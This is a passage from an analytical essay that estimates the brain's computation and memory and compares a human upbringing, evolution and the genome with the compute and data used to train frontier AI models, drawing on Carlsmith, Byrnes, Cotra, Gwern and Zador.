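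Byrnes's lower figure also assumes part of what the argument is meant to show, because it estimates the computation needed to run a program that nobody has written. Byrnes acknowledges this risk, and thinks that if he is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that AI researchers miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation and make up for it with scale.

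He offers one rough check against existing AI. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about a tenth of the cortex handles language and general concepts, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, then:

10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.1 × 0.3 s = 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought

He estimates that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, take 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much. A commenter estimated 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² for the brain, and concluded that the two were about equal within the uncertainty. Equating a thought with one pass through the model is very loose, and GPT-3 was much less capable than a person. But if the comparison is even roughly right, the brain doesn't use much less compute for language than a trained LLM does. Evidence for a better algorithm would then have to come mostly from how the brain learns, or from abilities that LLMs lack.

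### Why the brain might need far more

Dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives signals, can produce spikes of their own. One study of living animals found five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell bodies. The simple sum leaves this activity out because it treats dendrites as wires that only carry inputs to the cell body.

The most striking evidence for a high figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (preprint 2019, journal publication 2021). They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers, each 128 channels wide. When they removed the currents through one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

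Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network performs about ten million multiply-and-add steps for each simulated millisecond. Each step counts as two FLOP, so for the whole brain:

10⁷ steps × 2 FLOP × 1,000 ms/s × 10¹¹ neurons = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

That is two million times his central figure. He finds the result suggestive but doesn't treat it as strong evidence. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network would probably suffice. They also fitted the neuron's voltage and spikes very precisely, and nobody knows how much of that precision the brain needs for its tasks. More fundamentally, predicting a system can take far more computation than the system performs. Forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for example, even though the hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Similarly, 2 × 10²¹ is an estimate of the computation needed to imitate neurons, and we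 can infer little from it about the computation needed to do what they accomplish.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether a single living neuron can learn a task that takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. If it can, it has something like the network's computational power. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence for high estimates of the brain's computation. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

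Carlsmith also describes an argument that dendrites can't add much computation. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold-like function that takes ten FLOP, the total is about 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are split among ten branches, each of which applies its own function before passing its result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because a tree can't have more branching points than inputs, the increase can never exceed a factor of about eleven. The argument has a gap, however, because the mechanistic sum counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a model has to update every branch every millisecond, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could raise the total by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

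Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher, also estimated about 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2015. He modelled each neuron as something like a small convolutional network, the kind then dominant in image recognition, and attributed almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum. He considered the figure a lower bound because it left out learning and most of the chemistry inside cells. Its close agreement with the figure from Beniaguev's network is weak confirmation, because both calculations assume that a neuron performs as much computation as the artificial network it resembles.

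The brain's chemistry could also add to the total. Neurons release peptides and gases that spread to neighbouring cells, and neurons also change which genes they use. One author whom Carlsmith cites put the chemical computation in a neuron at a million operations a second, which for 10¹¹ neurons comes to 10¹⁷, the top of the mechanistic range. Another counted proteins as processors and reached 10²¹. Carlsmith doubts that chemical signals other than the ordinary ones at synapses add much, because they mostly travel slowly and affect whole groups of cells at once. Peptide release can also be rare, since a nerve ending may fire about 400 times before it releases one packet. The neuroscientist Eve Marder warned him that slow and fast processes in the brain interact, so it may not be safe to estimate their computation separately.

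Estimates from people who simulate brains are higher still, and they depend almost entirely on the level of detail. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for large brain simulations, estimated that a very detailed simulation would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and that one following the brain's molecules in real time would need 4 × 10²⁹. A 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gives estimates from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that includes the random behaviour of single molecules. A molecular simulation could be useful in medicine, but the compute it needs is almost no guide to how much an AI needs, just as the compute needed to simulate a calculator is no guide to how much multiplication needs.

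### How much the brain stores

All these figures apply only if a computer has enough memory and can read it fast enough. In practice, that can be harder to achieve than the processing speed. When Izhikevich simulated a brain, storing all the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's wiring at every time step.

One way to estimate the brain's memory is to multiply the number of synapses by the bits each can hold. Estimates in the studies Carlsmith collected range from a quarter of a bit per synapse to at least 4.7 bits. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses that each hold one bit, it can store about 12 terabytes. If it has 10¹⁵ synapses that each hold 4.7 bits, it can store nearly 600 terabytes.

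Byrnes argued in 2023 that an adult has learned far less than this, at most about 10¹¹ bits, or roughly ten gigabytes. He assumed that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and that it contained a hundred times as much information as any person has learned about the subjects it covered, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. A person's knowledge of those subjects would then fit in about one gigabyte. He guessed that this knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, which gives ten gigabytes for the whole cortex. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would store about the same amount.

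This works out to a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which surprised Byrnes too. He suggests that the brain needs many copies of the same knowledge because its synapses both store information and do calculations. Each small patch of the visual cortex, for example, must learn to detect edges for itself, while an artificial network can learn this once and apply the same weights across the whole image.

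In 2024 he loosened the bound to about 100 gigabytes, or 10¹² bits, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also accepted that he had confused how much information a brain has stored with how much it can store. A learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be true. He thinks this spare capacity matters for less than 1% of the brain's activity, so a running AGI could mostly use a smaller, compressed store. This estimate is a guess about an unknown algorithm, and it matters a good deal because the AGI he has in mind would keep learning as it worked.

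Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, is the other constraint. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read ten gigabytes of knowledge a hundred times a second. Byrnes thinks that would be plenty, since people seem to use only a small part of what they know at any moment. Under his revised bound of 100 gigabytes, the card could read everything only ten times a second, and the knowledge would not fit in its 24 gigabytes of memory.

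The commenter who recalculated how much computation GPT-3 uses raised a more serious objection. Graphics cards reach their rated speed only when they multiply dense blocks of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse. Running a brain-sized network as dense blocks of mostly zeros would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. Running a single copy would also require reading about 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which would take a hundred RTX 4090s. Compressing the network wouldn't necessarily help, because compact representations often take more computation to use. Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't seem to get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does, so he doubts that the brain's many synapses are there to save computation.

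Limited memory is therefore a stronger reason than limited FLOP/s to doubt the claim about a single gaming PC. Memory is a smaller problem for a data centre, which can spread a network over many chips and run many copies together.

### The estimates side by side

A sensible working figure for the brain's compute is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Estimates near 10²¹ mostly measure the compute needed to imitate neurons in detail, and figures below 10¹⁴ depend on an algorithm that nobody has found. Across the plausible range, the number of agents that a given stock of chips could run varies by a factor of ten thousand.

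| Source of estimate | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina, scaled up by Carlsmith | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations/s | The retina only detects edges and motion |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Each arriving spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP |
| Carlsmith, visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Image recognition uses 0.003% to 1% of the brain |
| Christiano, communication | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less | The brain balances communication and computation as a V100 does |
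| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less | Programmers know the algorithm and run it directly |
| AI Impacts, communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | The brain has the same balance as a supercomputer |
| Deep networks of the retina, scaled up by Carlsmith | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s | The retina needs as much computation as the networks that predict its spikes |
| Commenter on Byrnes's essay | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | A graphics card runs the sparse brain as dense blocks |
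| Markram, detailed simulation | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | The computer must reproduce the cells in detail |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ FLOP/s | Each neuron works like a small convolutional network |
| Beniaguev's network, scaled up by Carlsmith | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | Every neuron needs its own seven-layer network |
| Carlsmith, limit method | At most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | An ideal computer spends twenty watts on erasing bits |
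| Memory, from counting synapses | 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ bits | Each synapse holds 1 to 4.7 bits |
| Memory, Byrnes | At most 10¹¹ bits, later 10¹² | Only what a person has learned counts, after compression |

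## How does growing up compare with training a frontier model?

To compare the cost of a human upbringing with the cost of training an AI model, researchers multiply brain compute by the time a person takes to grow up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at the central estimate:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Lifetime compute is the brain's compute per second multiplied by the number of seconds in about thirty years. Plausible values for brain compute run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so lifetime compute could be anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The choice of age matters much less. Byrnes remarks in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that the smartest fifteen-year-olds program better than most adults, but counting only the first fifteen years would just halve the total.

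Ajeya Cotra, a researcher then at Open Philanthropy, estimated that 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019. It costs much less now. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Suppose it runs at 40% of that speed and rents for $2.50 an hour:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10⁹ s ≈ 700,000 chip-hours

700,000 hours × $2.50 = $1.75 million

Electricity is a small part of this cost. On the newer Rubin chips, again at 40% of peak, the run would use about 430 megawatt-hours, some eighty times the energy a brain uses in thirty years. That electricity would cost $42,000 at the American industrial price.

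### Frontier models measured in lifetimes

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of a lifetime's compute. Frontier models have since used well over a lifetime's compute, though less than many people assumed. Kaplan (2026) published data on how Anthropic's models have improved at predicting text in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) adds that many used "considerably less" and that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows text prediction.

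In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses at what lies behind such a number. He thinks a Claude Opus 4 model may use about 450 billion weights for each token and may have trained on about sixty tokens per weight, or 27 trillion tokens. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹ weights) × (2.7 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

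| Training run | FLOP | Human lifetimes, at 10²⁴ FLOP each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| GPT-4, on the estimate Byrnes cites | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 models, Nesov's guess | 7 × 10²⁵ | 70 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.0, Nesov's guess | 3 × 10²⁶ | 300 |

On the central estimate, most of these models took less than a hundred times as much compute as a person. The uncertainty about the brain's compute is larger than that gap. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP equals one lifetime, and if it runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, the same run equals ten thousand lifetimes. The comparison also leaves out evolution on the human side and the experiments that engineers ran before training on the AI side.

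### Cotra's lifetime anchor

Cotra used lifetime compute as one input to a forecast. Her 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of compute can train a general intelligence. Because people can disagree about what counts as training a brain, she used six hypotheses, or anchors. One counts all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved, and another, the lifetime anchor, counts only what one brain does while growing up.

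She started from 10²⁴ FLOP and multiplied it by a factor for how much worse a machine might be at learning than a brain. She centred that factor on 1,000, which puts the middle of the range near 10²⁷ FLOP. She gave the hypothesis a weight of 5%.

Byrnes quotes two of her reasons. First, the lifetime anchor seemed to her to require a model that used only 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per second of experience, which would make it far more efficient than a brain. The model would also have to learn from tasks that give feedback within seconds, but she expected the important skills to require much longer ones. Second, she thought that if a training run a hundred or a thousand times larger than AlphaStar's were enough to transform the world, some company would probably have tried one already. DeepMind had spent about 10²³ FLOP on AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, and several companies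 could have afforded the larger run.

Byrnes replies that companies can't train with an algorithm nobody has discovered. This answers Cotra's second reason only for readers who already believe such an algorithm exists, which his essay assumes from the start. Cotra was asking about methods like those in use, and the objection was sound for those in 2020.

Her first reason looks weaker now. On Nesov's guess, an Opus 4 model writing ten tokens a second uses about 10¹³ FLOP/s, a hundredth of the central estimate for the brain. That is still ten times the top of her range, but much closer to the case she called "quite unlikely" than to the brain estimate.

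Cotra and Byrnes also disagree about the factor of 1,000. Cotra supported it partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, which tend to take fewer resources to make and run. Byrnes calls this double-counting, because Carlsmith's estimate is in FLOP and so already translates what neurons do into chip operations. Similarly, he argues, if a chip needs ten thousand times the brain's power to do the brain's computation, nobody should multiply that by another thousand because human inventions are usually wasteful. He puts the factor well below one, since a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could run it without simulating neurons.

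He is right about how much computation it takes to run the brain's algorithm. But Cotra's factor also covered the chance that engineers will use a different algorithm that needs more computation to learn the same things, and FLOP estimates for the brain don't account for that.

### Counting what a child takes in

The size of the data gap depends heavily on the unit. The hundred million words a child encounters by age twelve are roughly 130 million tokens. Nesov's guess of 27 trillion training tokens is about 200,000 times that.

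But children also see, hear and touch things. By a common rough estimate, the eyes send the brain ten million bits a second. Twelve years contain about 250 million waking seconds, so a twelve-year-old has received about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ bits through the eyes. If each token takes sixteen bits to store, the model's training set comes to about 4 × 10¹⁴ bits. Measured this way, the child has had about six times as much data as the model.

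| Unit | Child, to age twelve | Model | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, as tokens | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 2.7 × 10¹³ | The model, by 200,000 times |
| One image a second, at 500 tokens each | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 2.7 × 10¹³ | The model, by 200 times |
| Raw bits | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁴ | The child, by 6 times |

The middle row follows an argument in Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026). Attempts to measure the information in a picture usually find that it is equivalent to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Even that overstates what a child learns, because one second of looking at a room is much like the next. Gwern therefore considers the raw bit rate meaningless. He adds that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems), which would be hard to explain if people needed all those bits.

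Counting only words, by contrast, understates a child's data because it omits sensory experience. A child who learns the word "cup" has usually handled a few cups first. Words are a sensible unit for vocabulary and grammar, and the gap of 200,000 is roughly right for them. For general intelligence, the right unit would be something like useful information. Nobody knows how to measure that, so the gap could be smaller by several orders of magnitude.

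### Why less data need not mean less compute

By the age of twelve, a brain at the central estimate has done about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Nesov's figure for an Opus 4 model is almost 200 times that. So when we count data in words, the data gap is about a thousand times larger than the compute gap. The two fit together because the brain does far more computation for each word it hears:

- child: 4 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 1.3 × 10⁸ tokens ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per token
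- model: 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 2.7 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 3 × 10¹² FLOP per token

Most of the child's computation has nothing to do with words. If a tenth of it is used for language, the brain still uses about a hundred times as much computation per token as the model does.

The brain may also have many more adjustable connections than a frontier model. It has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, over 200 times the number of weights that Nesov's hypothetical model applies to each token and about thirty times the model's total. A synapse isn't equivalent to a weight, and many synapses may hold copies of the same knowledge. But the comparison suggests how a learner could need little data and still use a lot of compute, since a larger network improves more with each example. Engineers usually choose a smaller network anyway, because each training step costs less, and with plenty of text available the smaller network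 ends up better for the same money. To that extent, the data gap arises because AI companies have had more text than they could afford to process, while a child has a large brain and hears relatively few words.

Making the network larger probably can't close the gap by itself. In the scaling laws that engineers use to plan training runs, too few weights and too little data each add error, and adding weights doesn't reduce the error from too little data. A network that learned from as few words as a child gets would have to be trained in some other way.

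### Gwern's proposal

One possible explanation, from Gwern, is that LLMs learn too much by memorising. He thinks training pushes a network towards the nearest set of weights that predicts its data well, which is often a patchwork of remembered facts and shortcuts. There may be weights further away that carry out the underlying rule, but ordinary training stops before it reaches them.

His main evidence is an effect called grokking. Researchers trained a small network on simple arithmetic problems, and it soon got every training example right but almost every new one wrong. They kept training it, with a penalty on large weights. Much later, it began to get the new examples right too, because it had replaced its memorised answers with a general method.

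To get the same effect in a language model, Gwern would build a network of more than ten trillion weights, perhaps a hundred trillion, and train it on only about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, would repeatedly rise very high and fall again. Each rise would throw ("catapult") the network out of its current solution so that it could settle into a better one as the rate fell. He expects the network to look bad for most of its training and to remember little of what it read, but to generalise much better at the end. He compares this to children, who forget most of their early years and go through phases of odd mistakes.

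Nobody seems to have tested this at anything like the intended size. Gwern writes that there is "essentially no research" on language models above ten trillion weights, or on cyclical learning rates in large ones. He suggests starting with arithmetic, by setting aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and checking whether the new schedule makes a small model improve on them at a faster rate as training grows, even if it does worse on average. Another test would be to train a small image classifier and check whether it resists adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. Grokking in toy networks shows that the effect exists, but gives little reason to expect it across all of language.

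The compute it would need is also uncertain. One pass through 130 million tokens with a hundred trillion weights takes:

6 × 10¹⁴ weights × 1.3 × 10⁸ tokens ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP

Thirteen passes would use one lifetime of compute, while 1,300 would use as much as a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Gwern describes the training as taking relatively few steps, but he also expects it to need many steps in sequence, and grokking is slow even in tiny networks. The weights alone would fill the memory of 2,500 H100s. Gwern hopes engineers could prune the finished network to a much smaller size, and the proposal could increase the number of agents a data centre can run only if the pruning worked.

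### The ratio of training to running

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes describes a puzzle about training and running compute that is largely the data gap in another form. A competent twenty-year-old engineer has used about twenty times as much brain compute growing up as they use in a year of work. For AI, Byrnes cites an estimate from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that training would take "several hundred million" times as much compute as running the model for a year. That ratio is seven orders of magnitude larger than the human one, and Byrnes could not explain the difference.

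Some algebra makes the gap less mysterious. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token and running takes about two, so the number of weights cancels out:

training ÷ one year of running = 3 × training tokens ÷ tokens processed in a year

A model running at ten tokens a second processes about 3.2 × 10⁸ tokens in a year. If it was trained on 27 trillion tokens, as Nesov guesses, the ratio is about 260,000, four orders of magnitude above the human figure. For the ratio to reach several hundred million at that speed, the training set would have to be about a thousand times larger. Karnofsky was extrapolating to future models, while Byrnes compared Karnofsky's result with people today. The ratio is lower still for models that write long chains of reasoning, because they process more tokens for the same amount of work.

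The remaining gap exists because a model is trained on far more text than it could process in a human lifetime at working speed. At ten tokens a second, 27 trillion tokens would take 85,000 years.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI, says that people get so little training for the size of their brains because they die too soon. Under the scaling laws, a network as large as the brain would ideally train for millions of years. A common rule of thumb from those laws, twenty tokens per weight, gives six million years of reading for 10¹⁴ synapses. Humans could not have evolved to live that long. Byrnes sees some truth in this explanation but doubts that it is most of the answer. He thinks the brain's memory is too small for it to be right, that people's skills tend to level off sooner than the theory implies, and that scaling laws for LLMs may not apply to the cortex at all.

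If Shulman is right, the brain doesn't learn very efficiently for its size. The same 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve more if used to train a smaller network on more data, which is roughly how AI companies already train their models.

### Training on one gaming card

Byrnes applies the human ratio to his estimate for running an AGI. If one RTX 4090 can run it at human speed, and training takes twenty times as much compute as a year of running, then twenty years on the same card would train it from scratch:

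8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s × 6.3 × 10⁸ s ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

This is close to the 2 × 10²² FLOP implied by his 2025 essay, which would take the card nearly eight years. Twenty cards could do the longer job in one year if the work divided evenly. A single card would take about 380 years to match the central estimate for lifetime compute.

The work might not divide so easily, since each of a child's experiences builds on the last. Byrnes sees some evidence that it could in AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained in fourteen days. At the same pace, 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days, and a brain-like learner would go through about eighty seconds of experience per second. He admits that this holds only if the unknown algorithm runs in parallel as well as AlphaStar did. He also expects such a system to learn mostly from videos, books and virtual worlds, which a computer can speed up, with a little real-world practice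 at the end.

The ratio of twenty adds little support to his claim. It would hold for any system that takes twenty years to learn and uses the same amount of computation per second whether it is learning or working. The argument depends mainly on the assumptions that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough and that programmers can find an algorithm that learns as quickly as a person does.

### What the extra compute buys

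A frontier model knows far more subjects than any person. Gwern doubts that anyone alive could come close to even a mediocre 2024 LLM on a quiz as broad as the ones researchers give to models. If a model trained with a hundred human lifetimes of compute has the knowledge of a hundred specialists, it used about as much compute per specialist as a person does.

In one respect, that sum makes the model look too efficient compared with people. A hundred specialists all learned to speak, read and count, and a learner that had to do this only once should need much less than a hundred lifetimes to learn the rest. The sum also treats knowledge as the main result of training, whereas Byrnes thinks people's main advantage is in working out how to do things they have never done before. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP covers the whole brain, including computation for walking, smelling and recognising faces,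 which should not count towards training an engineer.

Some of a model's training also goes towards abilities that people lack. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, seems to predict the next word of a text better than people can, though it was far worse at almost everything else. Models can also become much more useful without predicting text any better. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were nearly equal at text prediction after the first stage of training. On Anthropic's index of general capability, they scored 130, 133 and 140.

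A fairer test would train a model to do one job as well as a person and nothing else, then compare the compute used with that of one human lifetime. This test may not be possible. Engineers train models on broad data partly because broad knowledge makes them better at each job, so a narrow model might need nearly as much compute as a broad one. If so, the broad model's knowledge of a hundred other subjects is a by-product, and dividing its training compute by a hundred would make it look far more efficient than it is.

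## How much did evolution build in before learning starts?

The estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human upbringing counts only learning after birth. Critics object that evolution had already done the part that takes the most compute. They compare a newborn to a trained AI model, and childhood to fine-tuning, the short extra training that adapts such a model to a particular job. If they are right, a child needs few examples for the same reason that a trained model needs few examples of a new task, and the brain is weak evidence that a better learning algorithm exists.

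Hoogland took this view when he counted evolution as the brain's training run. Byrnes replied that the genome is more like the code that sets up a training run, and that childhood is the run itself. Which analogy fits better depends on how much evolution could pass on to a newborn, which is a separate question from how much computation evolution's search used.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra's evolution anchor, the total computation of all nervous systems so far, is an estimate of the search cost. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. For a typical ancestor she used a nematode, a tiny worm. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive at any time, and she assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s:

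10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

That is 10¹⁷ human lifetimes of compute, or 10¹⁵ training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Small animals account for most of it because there are so many of them. The brains of all the people now alive together perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than those of the worms, and there were no people for nearly all of evolutionary history.

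Cotra gave about a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need even more compute than this. She thought engineers could easily improve on evolution, for example by using smaller populations. But her sum leaves out ancestors that had no neurons. It also leaves out the compute needed to simulate the world the animals lived in, as Nuño Sempere pointed out in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022). A commenter on Sempere's essay replied that fairly simple games might be enough. If simulating the world took as much compute as simulating the neurons, each worm's share would be 10,000 FLOP/s, enough for a very crude game.

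The 10⁴¹ FLOP anchor is weak evidence of how much evolution learned. A worm crawling away from salt adds to the total even if its life has no effect on the species. Natural selection also gets very little information from each animal, roughly the number of its offspring. The figure is the compute used by one extremely wasteful search. Engineers can reach many human abilities without repeating that search, as they have with today's models, which were trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP.

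### How much fits in the genome

Nearly everything that evolution passes on has to fit in the genome. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts the human genome at 3.2 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four letters, which takes two bits:

3.2 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6.4 × 10⁹ bits = 800 megabytes

Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of human DNA, or 80 megabytes. If half of that helps shape the brain, the brain's share is 40 megabytes. The one-half is a guess, but the conclusion would be the same if the true figure were several times larger or smaller than 40 megabytes.

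A full list of the brain's connections would be far bigger. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculates that picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses:

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

For comparison, Nesov's guesses about a Claude Opus 4 model imply a total of about three trillion weights, or three terabytes at one byte each.

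| What it holds | Size | Multiple of the brain's share of DNA |
|---|---|---|
| DNA that shapes the brain (rough guess) | 40 megabytes | 1 |
| The whole genome | 800 megabytes | 20 |
| What an adult has learned, on Byrnes's two bounds | 10 to 100 gigabytes | 250 to 2,500 |
| The weights of a frontier model | 3 terabytes | 75,000 |
| A list of the brain's connections | 460 terabytes | 12 million |

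A genome can be large enough to list every connection in a very small nervous system. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, note that the genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold up to 2 × 10⁸ bits, while a complete table of the connections between its 302 neurons takes only about 90,000 bits. The human genome is some thirty times larger than the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons. Our genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of every connection. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size.

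This counts against the fine-tuning analogy. Fine-tuning starts with trillions of weights that training has already set individually, but a newborn cannot have inherited a separate value for each synapse.

### What the genome's size doesn't show

A short program can still be very hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits in sixteen bytes, but guessing it would take around 10³⁸ attempts. Evolution does better than guesswork because it can keep partial improvements, but we can't tell from the genome's length how many improvements evolution needed.

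Cotra estimated the cost of such a search in another of her anchors, the genome anchor. She imagined training a system with only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, about 750 million. She assumed that each trial would last around five years of the system's life, because it takes years to tell whether one creature learns better than another. With one trial per byte, a simplified version of her sum is:

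10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 1.6 × 10⁸ s × 7.5 × 10⁸ trials ≈ 10³³ FLOP

Her full calculation gave 3 × 10³³ FLOP, equal to thirty million training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. A researcher who understood what the genome's rules accomplish could skip the search, but nobody understands that yet.

A child inherits more than the genome. DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, and a fertilised egg already contains working proteins arranged in a particular layout. Development also relies heavily on physics and chemistry, much as a short computer program relies on a chip and an operating system that it doesn't specify. So the genome's 800 megabytes are not a strict limit on inheritance. But the egg's machinery works in much the same way in animals with very simple brains, so it is unlikely to explain human intelligence.

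Forty megabytes could also hold a lot of rules, since it has room for almost seven million words of English. If the code for AGI fits in a few hundred lines, as *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* allows, the genome has space for both that code and a large stock of instincts. We can't tell from the genome's size how much of that space each takes up.

### Learning from scratch

Byrnes thinks more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, meaning that its signals become useful only through learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into two parts. A learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a region beneath the cortex), builds a model of the world and makes plans. A much smaller steering subsystem, in the brainstem and the hypothalamus, works from birth and supplies innate drives such as hunger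 and fear.

His argument relies on cortical uniformity, an idea the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle put forward in 1978. Mountcastle noticed that the areas of cortex that handle hearing, touch, movement and language look remarkably alike, and proposed that they all run the same basic algorithm. If so, they must do different jobs because they receive different inputs. This can happen in artificial networks, where engineers use the transformer, the design behind LLMs, for text, images, music and robot control.

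The cortex is not perfectly uniform. Some areas have three layers and others six or more, and the long-distance wiring between areas is far from random. Byrnes compares these differences to the settings an engineer chooses before training a model. He adds that the cortex changes gradually from three layers to six, which would be surprising if three-layer and six-layer areas ran unrelated algorithms.

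Learning from scratch is compatible with many instincts. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run. An innate drive can also train the rest of the brain. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches knowing what a good song sounds like but not how to sing one, and then learns by trial and error. The song would be innate in the ordinary sense even though a learning algorithm produced it.

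### Innate structure

Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate rather than the result of clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. He sees an obvious advantage in this, because if one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and a rival starts at 50% and takes a month to reach 98%, more of the first species will survive to breed.

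On this view, people who compare a network's training with a child's learning leave out most of the child's data, which the child inherited from its ancestors. Zador suggests that training a network on labelled examples could just as well be called "supervised evolution" as supervised learning.

His examples are strongest for animals that learn little. He calls humans an outlier because we spend so long learning. Byrnes can also attribute a colt's first steps to its brainstem. The evidence from infants is harder to interpret. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them. In experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others, infants of about three or four months looked longer when one solid object seemed to pass through another, which suggests that they expected it to stop. But babies that age have been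 awake for about a thousand hours, so they may have learned to expect this.

Part of the disagreement is about words. A convolutional network for images starts with random weights, but its wiring is based on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern can appear anywhere in the image. Byrnes counts this as learning from scratch, while Zador gives it as an example of the kind of constraint that evolution would build in. Zador also accepts that the cortex may repeat one basic circuit.

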